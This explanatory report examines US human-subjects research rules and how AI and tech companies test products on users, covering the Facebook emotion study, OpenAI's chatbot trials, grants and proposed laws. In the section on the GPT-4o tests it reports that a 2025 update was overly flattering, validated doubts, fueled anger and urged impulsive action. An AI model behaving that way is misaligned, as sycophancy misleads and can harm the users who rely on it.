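**If the users include minors,** category 3 is unavailable even for a short, harmless test. HHS-funded researchers also can't use category 2 to survey or interview children. Subpart D would generally require parents' permission and the children's agreement. If the board found more than minimal risk, the study would also have to be one of a few narrow types, such as research that may directly benefit the children in it. But category 4 still applies to children, so a study of teenagers' stored conversations can be exempt if the researchers record no identifiers.

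### Compliance without adequate protection

SACHRP concluded that much AI research is "compliant but not necessarily adequately protective" of the people in it. It objected that researchers were using exemptions written before AI and very large datasets became common.

SACHRP was most worried about identifiability. Researchers can remove names from a dataset, but someone may combine it with other data and work out who the people are. AI can also infer private facts that people never disclosed. The committee asked whether researchers could in effect create "virtual subjects" and study them without following the rule, even though the results revealed as much as research on named people. It urged the health secretary to reconsider whether identifiability was still a useful limit, and to define public and private information more carefully. It also wanted HHS to consider harms to groups when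 deciding which AI projects to fund, which is sensible given how little room the rule leaves IRBs to do so.

The 2018 Requirements call for regular reexaminations to keep the idea of identifiability up to date. Agencies must consult experts in re-identification, assess which technologies can turn anonymous data into identifiable data, and publish a list of those that do. The first reexamination was due by January 2020 at the latest, counting from the general compliance date. In October 2022, SACHRP called it "overdue". In April 2026, the Congressional Research Service described the duty without mentioning that any agency had carried it out.

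### The case for exemptions

The agencies defend the exemptions by arguing that an IRB that spends less time on questionnaires and online puzzles has more time for research that could seriously hurt someone. They also argued in the 2017 preamble that adults know what a survey is and can refuse to answer. They thought it would be wrong to extend the rule without good evidence of a problem to activities that usually carry very little risk. SACHRP agreed that exemptions try to balance the value of new knowledge against people's control over what happens to them, and did not think the approach was necessarily wrong.

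This is a good defense of categories 2 and 3, where people normally know they are taking part. It is weaker for category 4, where they usually don't know and so can't refuse.

The best data on the revision's effects comes from *Impact of the Revised Common Rule on Enhancing Human Research Subject Protections* (Tsan, 2025), which compared records from the VA's research facilities from 2016 through 2024. The number of exempt studies rose from 960 to 3,170, or from 6.1% to 21.9% of all active studies. Among audited studies, the share that needed continuing IRB review fell from 83.2% to 46.9%. So the revision probably saved researchers a lot of work.

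Tsan also concludes that the revision weakened protection. The rate of serious, unexpected harms from research showed no significant trend, but the share of required consent documents that were missing or unsigned rose from 0.03% to 0.12%. This is weak evidence against the revision, because there was no comparison group and the rate had already reached 0.11% in 2018, before most of the new rules took effect. Rosenfeld (2025), a reviewer who found the paper well presented, noted that there is still no commonly accepted direct measure of how well research subjects are protected. Tsan also counted only serious harms that an IRB had judged to be related to the research, so the count could easily miss harm in an exempt study that no IRB saw.

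## How AI companies study their users, and who reviews it

The best-known company experiment on users took place on Facebook in January 2012. In *Experimental evidence of massive-scale emotional contagion through social networks*, Kramer, Guillory and Hancock (2014) tested whether people pick up emotions from friends' posts without direct contact. For one week, Facebook altered the News Feeds of 689,003 people who used the site in English. Some saw fewer of their friends' positive posts and some saw fewer negative ones, while control groups lost a similar share of posts at random. Software identified emotional posts by their wording. Each post it picked out had a 10% to 90% chance of being hidden whenever the user loaded the feed, but it stayed visible on the friend's own page.

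The effects were tiny, at most 0.02 standard deviations. When Facebook hid positive posts, the share of positive words in users' own posts fell by 0.1 percentage points, or one word in a thousand, and the share of negative words rose by 0.04 points. Hiding negative posts had the opposite effect. The researchers counted words and did not ask users how they felt, so the study can't show whether it made anyone unhappy. They argued that such small effects still matter on a site as large as Facebook.

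Nobody told the users about the experiment. They had accepted Facebook's Data Use Policy when they opened their accounts, and the paper described this as informed consent. *Forbes* reported in 2014 that the policy did not mention research until four months after the experiment.

Guillory and Hancock were at Cornell at the time. According to the paper, all three authors designed the research, but only Kramer, a Facebook employee, ran it and analyzed the data. Cornell's IRB decided that the project did not fall under the university's program for protecting research subjects, because Facebook had conducted it for internal purposes. Cornell also said the study had no external funding, so no federal grant brought it under the Common Rule.

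The journal PNAS requires authors to follow the Common Rule but published the paper anyway. After a public outcry, editor-in-chief Verma wrote in *Editorial Expression of Concern and Correction* that Facebook had no obligation to follow the rule and that the rule did not stop the authors from using the data. He still called it "a matter of concern" that Facebook might not have fully respected the principles of getting consent and letting people opt out.

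### Volunteers and chat logs

OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab took much more care in a controlled trial reported in *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025). They enrolled 2,539 adults in the United States and asked them to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. They randomly assigned each person to use text, a neutral voice or a more engaging voice, and to discuss personal topics, impersonal topics or topics of their choice.

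The researchers obtained informed consent, gave participants information about mental health support, and paid $100 to those who finished. OpenAI removed any identifying details it found before passing the conversations to MIT. WCG, a commercial IRB, approved the trial. The paper's acknowledgments don't name a funder, and nothing in it suggests federal funding, so the Common Rule probably did not require any of this.

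In a month-long chatbot trial, people who spent more time with the chatbot ended the month lonelier, more dependent on it and less sociable. But they chose how much to use it, so the trial doesn't show that heavy use caused the difference. The trial also had no group that went without a chatbot. Only 981 people finished, so it could have missed harm to those who dropped out.

A companion study, *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (Phang, Lampe et al., 2025), used software to search more than 3 million conversations between ordinary users and ChatGPT for signs of loneliness, dependence and affection for the chatbot. OpenAI followed about 6,000 heavy users of its voice mode for up to three months, and 4,076 people answered a voluntary survey.

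The study protected users' conversations mainly through privacy measures rather than consent. No human read the conversations, and the study kept only the labels that software assigned to them. However, OpenAI linked those labels to internal user identifiers so that it could follow people over time. If the Common Rule had applied, the study would probably have needed IRB review and a waiver of consent because of those identifiers, instead of qualifying for an exemption.

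Phang and colleagues also explain that they recruited volunteers for the trial instead of experimenting on OpenAI's existing users because they believe users should be "informed of and opt in to" any experiment on emotional well-being. This is a good principle, and it goes beyond what the Common Rule requires of OpenAI.

### The tests before the GPT-4o update

It is less clear whether OpenAI applies the principle to its routine product tests. In late April 2025, within weeks of publishing the trial, the company updated GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, and withdrew the update days later because it was too flattering. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the updated model also validated people's doubts, fueled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

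Before the release, OpenAI ran A/B tests that gave the new model to a small number of users. In such tests it looks at thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, side-by-side preferences and patterns of use. The users seemed to like the update. Some of the company's expert testers thought the model "felt" slightly off, but OpenAI trusted the users' reactions and released it. The company later admitted that the tests had not measured the right things to reveal the problem.

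OpenAI's account is unusually frank, but it omits how many people were in the tests, how long the tests lasted and whether anyone was harmed. It also includes no mention of an ethics review or a request for consent. Either may have happened, but outsiders can't check. OpenAI would probably have disclosed even less if the launch had gone well.

A new personality can affect users the same way whether a company calls the test research or product development. In the trial with MIT, researchers got full consent before giving people a more or less engaging chatbot. OpenAI could argue that it didn't need such consent when it tested which model people preferred, because it wasn't studying their emotional well-being. But if the company's label decides who is asked for consent, the principle protects only people in studies the company already regards as sensitive.

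Since then, OpenAI has promised to treat problems with a model's personality as a reason to block a launch. It also plans an opt-in "alpha" phase for some updates, in which users could choose to try a model early and give feedback. However, volunteers may not be the people most likely to be hurt by a flattering chatbot, so OpenAI would still have to look for harm among everyone else.

### Grants for research on teenagers

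OpenAI also pays outsiders to study its effects. In December 2025, *Funding grants for new research into AI and mental health* (2025) offered up to $2 million and drew more than 1,000 entries. On September 8, 2026, *Funding grants for new research into AI and teen development* (2026) offered $5 million for research on people aged 13 to 17, with up to $1 million per project.

Applicants for OpenAI funding who want to study minors must explain which ethics body will review the work, how they will obtain consent and the teenagers' own agreement, and what they will do if a participant reveals harm. OpenAI attaches these conditions to its money, much as a federal agency does, but they don't cover its own tests on teenagers.

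*The Experiment Already Running* (2026), a SmarterArticles blog post, objects that OpenAI announced ChatGPT for Teens on August 18, three weeks before it asked for research on how AI affects teenagers. The complaint is fair, but teenagers were already using ChatGPT, and a delay would have left them without the new version's restrictions, such as quiet hours and alerts to parents about high-risk conversations.

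The terms of the grants are a bigger problem. OpenAI's own experts and advisors choose the projects, and they may prefer studies that involve ChatGPT. The company strongly encourages grantees to publish but does not require it, and SmarterArticles points out that this does not guarantee their right to publish. It also notes that OpenAI wants an interim update in the first quarter of 2027, only a few months after it notifies the winners, which leaves little time for ethics review and a serious study of minors. However, OpenAI's selection criteria favor projects that would produce trustworthy findings even if those findings were bad for AI companies.

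### What voluntary review can stop

Facebook set up its own review process after the emotion study. Two of its employees, Molly Jackman and Lauri Kanerva, described it in *Evolving the IRB* (2016). Managers who know the subject review research proposals and send the more sensitive ones to a wider group that includes legal and policy staff. The reviewers consider the likely benefits, possible harm, privacy, and whether the study fits what people expect of Facebook. Such a group can stop a study before it starts, and it understands the product better than an outside board would. But its members work for the company that wants the results, and users can't appeal to anyone if it approves a reckless study.

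Some companies pay independent IRBs to review their research. The genetic testing company 23andMe has sent much of its research to an outside board, even when the data were not identifiable, according to *There Oughta Be a Law*. Microsoft and Fitbit used outside boards for some projects and reviewed most of the others internally. An outside board doesn't answer to the product team, but the company pays it and decides which studies to send, so the board can't stop an A/B test that the company never submits.

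Apple's App Store guidelines require apps that conduct health research on people to get approval from an independent ethics board, and Apple can refuse apps that don't comply. The requirement doesn't cover a company that only changes its chatbot's personality.

Conferences and journals can refuse a paper only after the experiment is over, and they seldom require ethics review. McKee (2023), in *Human Participants in AI Research*, used a language model to check papers from two large AI conferences, NeurIPS and AAAI, between 2021 and 2023. Among papers that collected new data from people, 25.8% reported independent ethics review (53.6% at NeurIPS and 9.9% at AAAI). Some researchers may have had a review and not mentioned it, so these figures don't show how many studies went without one.

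Asking authors about their research practices helps only if the question is hard to avoid. In 2021 NeurIPS introduced a checklist that asked about payment and, "if applicable", IRB approval. *The ethical ambiguity of AI data enrichment* (Hawkins and Mittelstadt, 2023) examined papers that used crowdworkers, people who do small paid tasks online. The share that disclosed payment rose from 12% to 54% in a year, but the share that mentioned IRB review rose only from 18% to 19%. One likely reason is that many AI researchers don't think of crowdworkers as human subjects, so they can decide the IRB question doesn't apply.

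**Stanford's Ethics and Society Review** takes place before the research begins. *ESR* (Bernstein, Rajala and colleagues, 2021) describes how the university's AI institute withholds grants until researchers have discussed their project's risks to society with a faculty panel. The panel can consider the long-range social effects that the Common Rule tells IRBs to leave out. It reviewed 41 proposals in its first year, and 58% of the researchers who responded said the review had influenced their design. The panel can recommend against a grant, but the institute makes the final decision.

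Withholding grants works because academics need them, but a product team at an AI company doesn't, so the company would have to withhold something else. Bernstein and colleagues suggest using hiring decisions. Access to users might work better, because a team can't run an A/B test without it.

Some AI companies have wider ethics programs. Microsoft Research has had one since 2013, and it considers effects on communities as well as individuals. McKee, of Google DeepMind, recommends ethical practices for all AI research with human participants, but his paper is advice to researchers, not company policy. OpenAI's statement about emotional well-being is more specific, but it comes from a research paper and doesn't identify who would enforce it.

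### The A/B illusion

The simplest argument for stricter rules is that an experiment can hurt a user just as badly whoever funds it. Companies often object that informed consent doesn't work online. Sedenberg and Hoffmann (2016), in *Recovering the History of Informed Consent for Data Science*, respond that consent has always changed to suit the research. In 1953, for example, the research hospital of the National Institutes of Health required an explanation and voluntary agreement for every patient, but a signed statement only when a procedure involved "unusual hazard". A technology company could likewise set stricter consent requirements for riskier experiments.

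Meyer, who wrote *There Oughta Be a Law*, thinks that many objections to company experiments rest on a mistake she calls the "A/B illusion". People would accept a company imposing either policy A or policy B on everyone without testing it, but they object when the company gives A to half its users and B to the rest to find out which is better. Facebook, for example, already chose which posts people saw in their News Feed without asking for their consent. In Meyer's view, an experiment can be the more responsible choice because the company learns how its policies affect people.

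She and her colleagues tested the idea in 16 studies with 5,873 participants, reported in *Objecting to experiments that compare two unobjectionable policies or treatments* (2019). In one scenario, a hospital director wants doctors to follow safety steps and either prints the steps on their badges or hangs them on posters. Participants tended to find either plan appropriate, but they were less happy with a director who randomly assigned patients to one or the other to see which saved more lives. The pattern also appeared among people with more education and among professionals in the relevant fields.

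Robert Mislavsky, Berkeley Dietvorst and Uri Simonsohn reached a different conclusion in *Critical Condition* (2020). In their studies, people disliked a company's experiment no more than they disliked the worst policy it tested. This could explain the anger at Facebook. Many people would object if Facebook hid friends' happy posts from all its users, so it is consistent for them to object when Facebook does this to some users for a week.

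Meyer's group then ran five studies in which 1,955 participants each judged both the policies and the experiment. Many still disapproved of the experiment while approving of both policies. This suggests that the illusion is real, but it doesn't show that the illusion explains every objection. Surveys of what people dislike also can't establish what companies owe them.

The hospital example also leaves out hidden aims and conflicts of interest, both of which matter in company research. The director's aim is obvious and good for patients, while a company may not tell users what it is trying to achieve. A test of which chatbot keeps lonely people talking longest could look the same to an outsider as a test of which one helps them most. McKee warns that a company's study can serve its commercial goals at participants' expense, and that confidentiality agreements may discourage people from reporting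 harm. Meyer's argument works best when users would accept both options if they knew the reasons for them.

Both sides can cite the GPT-4o update. OpenAI exposed far more people to the flattering model by releasing it than by testing it, so a law that burdened only the tests could have increased the harm by encouraging the company to skip them. But the tests didn't protect users, because OpenAI measured what people liked without detecting what was bad for them.

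### Would companies just stop publishing?

In *Misjudgements will drive social trials underground* (*Nature*, 2014), Meyer and other bioethicists also warned that if companies are punished for publishing experiments, they may keep running them in secret. The Facebook study caused an outcry because Facebook published it, while companies that kept similar tests to themselves avoided one.

The risk that companies will keep their research secret is a strong objection to rules that apply only when a company publishes or works with a university, because secrecy lets the company escape them. It is a weaker objection to a duty that applies to the experiment itself. Secrecy would then be a violation, although regulators would need a way to detect it.

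### The remedies on offer

The DETOUR Act, which Senators Mark Warner and Deb Fischer first introduced in 2019, is the proposal aimed most directly at company experiments. It would have required online services with more than 100 million users to get consent for experiments, disclose them and submit them to independent review. The 2023 version lapsed when that Congress ended in January 2025.

| Remedy | Who proposed it | What it would mean for a secret test of two chatbot personalities |
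|---|---|---|
| Extend federal protections to all research by statute | National Bioethics Advisory Commission, 2001 | The company would need independent review if the test counted as research |
| Require consent only for sensitive experiments | Phang and colleagues, as a principle and not a law | Users would have to opt in if the test concerned emotional well-being |
| Make companies disclose their experiments | Warner and Fischer | A large service would have to tell users at least every 90 days about experiments meant to increase engagement |
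| Require an independent board | Warner and Fischer | A board registered with the FTC would review behavioral experiments at large services |

A statute that extended the Common Rule unchanged would also extend its exemptions and waivers, and companies could still argue that product testing isn't research. A lighter duty would spare harmless tests, but someone has to decide which tests are harmless. If the company decides, it may judge by its own purpose, as it could have with GPT-4o. It would be better to base the duty on what is being changed, such as the personality of a chatbot that people confide in.

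Disclosure is cheaper and would make it harder for companies to experiment in secret, but users might learn of an experiment only after it had harmed them. Disclosure to a regulator can be useful even if the public never sees it. In September 2025, the FTC ordered seven companies, including OpenAI, Alphabet and Meta, to hand over information about their chatbots. According to SmarterArticles, the order covered the safeguards they had tested or put in place, broken down by users' age.

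Independent boards can act earlier, but their usefulness depends largely on what they review. The Obama White House's 2015 draft of a consumer privacy bill would have let FTC-approved boards allow companies to analyze personal data in unexpected ways if the benefits outweighed the privacy risks. *There Oughta Be a Law* notes that the criteria resembled the Common Rule's conditions for waiving consent. However, the draft was about privacy, and a chatbot can distress someone without misusing any data.

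The main chatbot bill before the Senate in the fall of 2026, the GUARD Act from Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal, would ban AI companions for minors. The Judiciary Committee approved it unanimously in April 2026, but the full Senate had not yet voted on it in October. The ban would keep minors out of experiments on companion chatbots, but companies could still test those products on adults without asking their consent.
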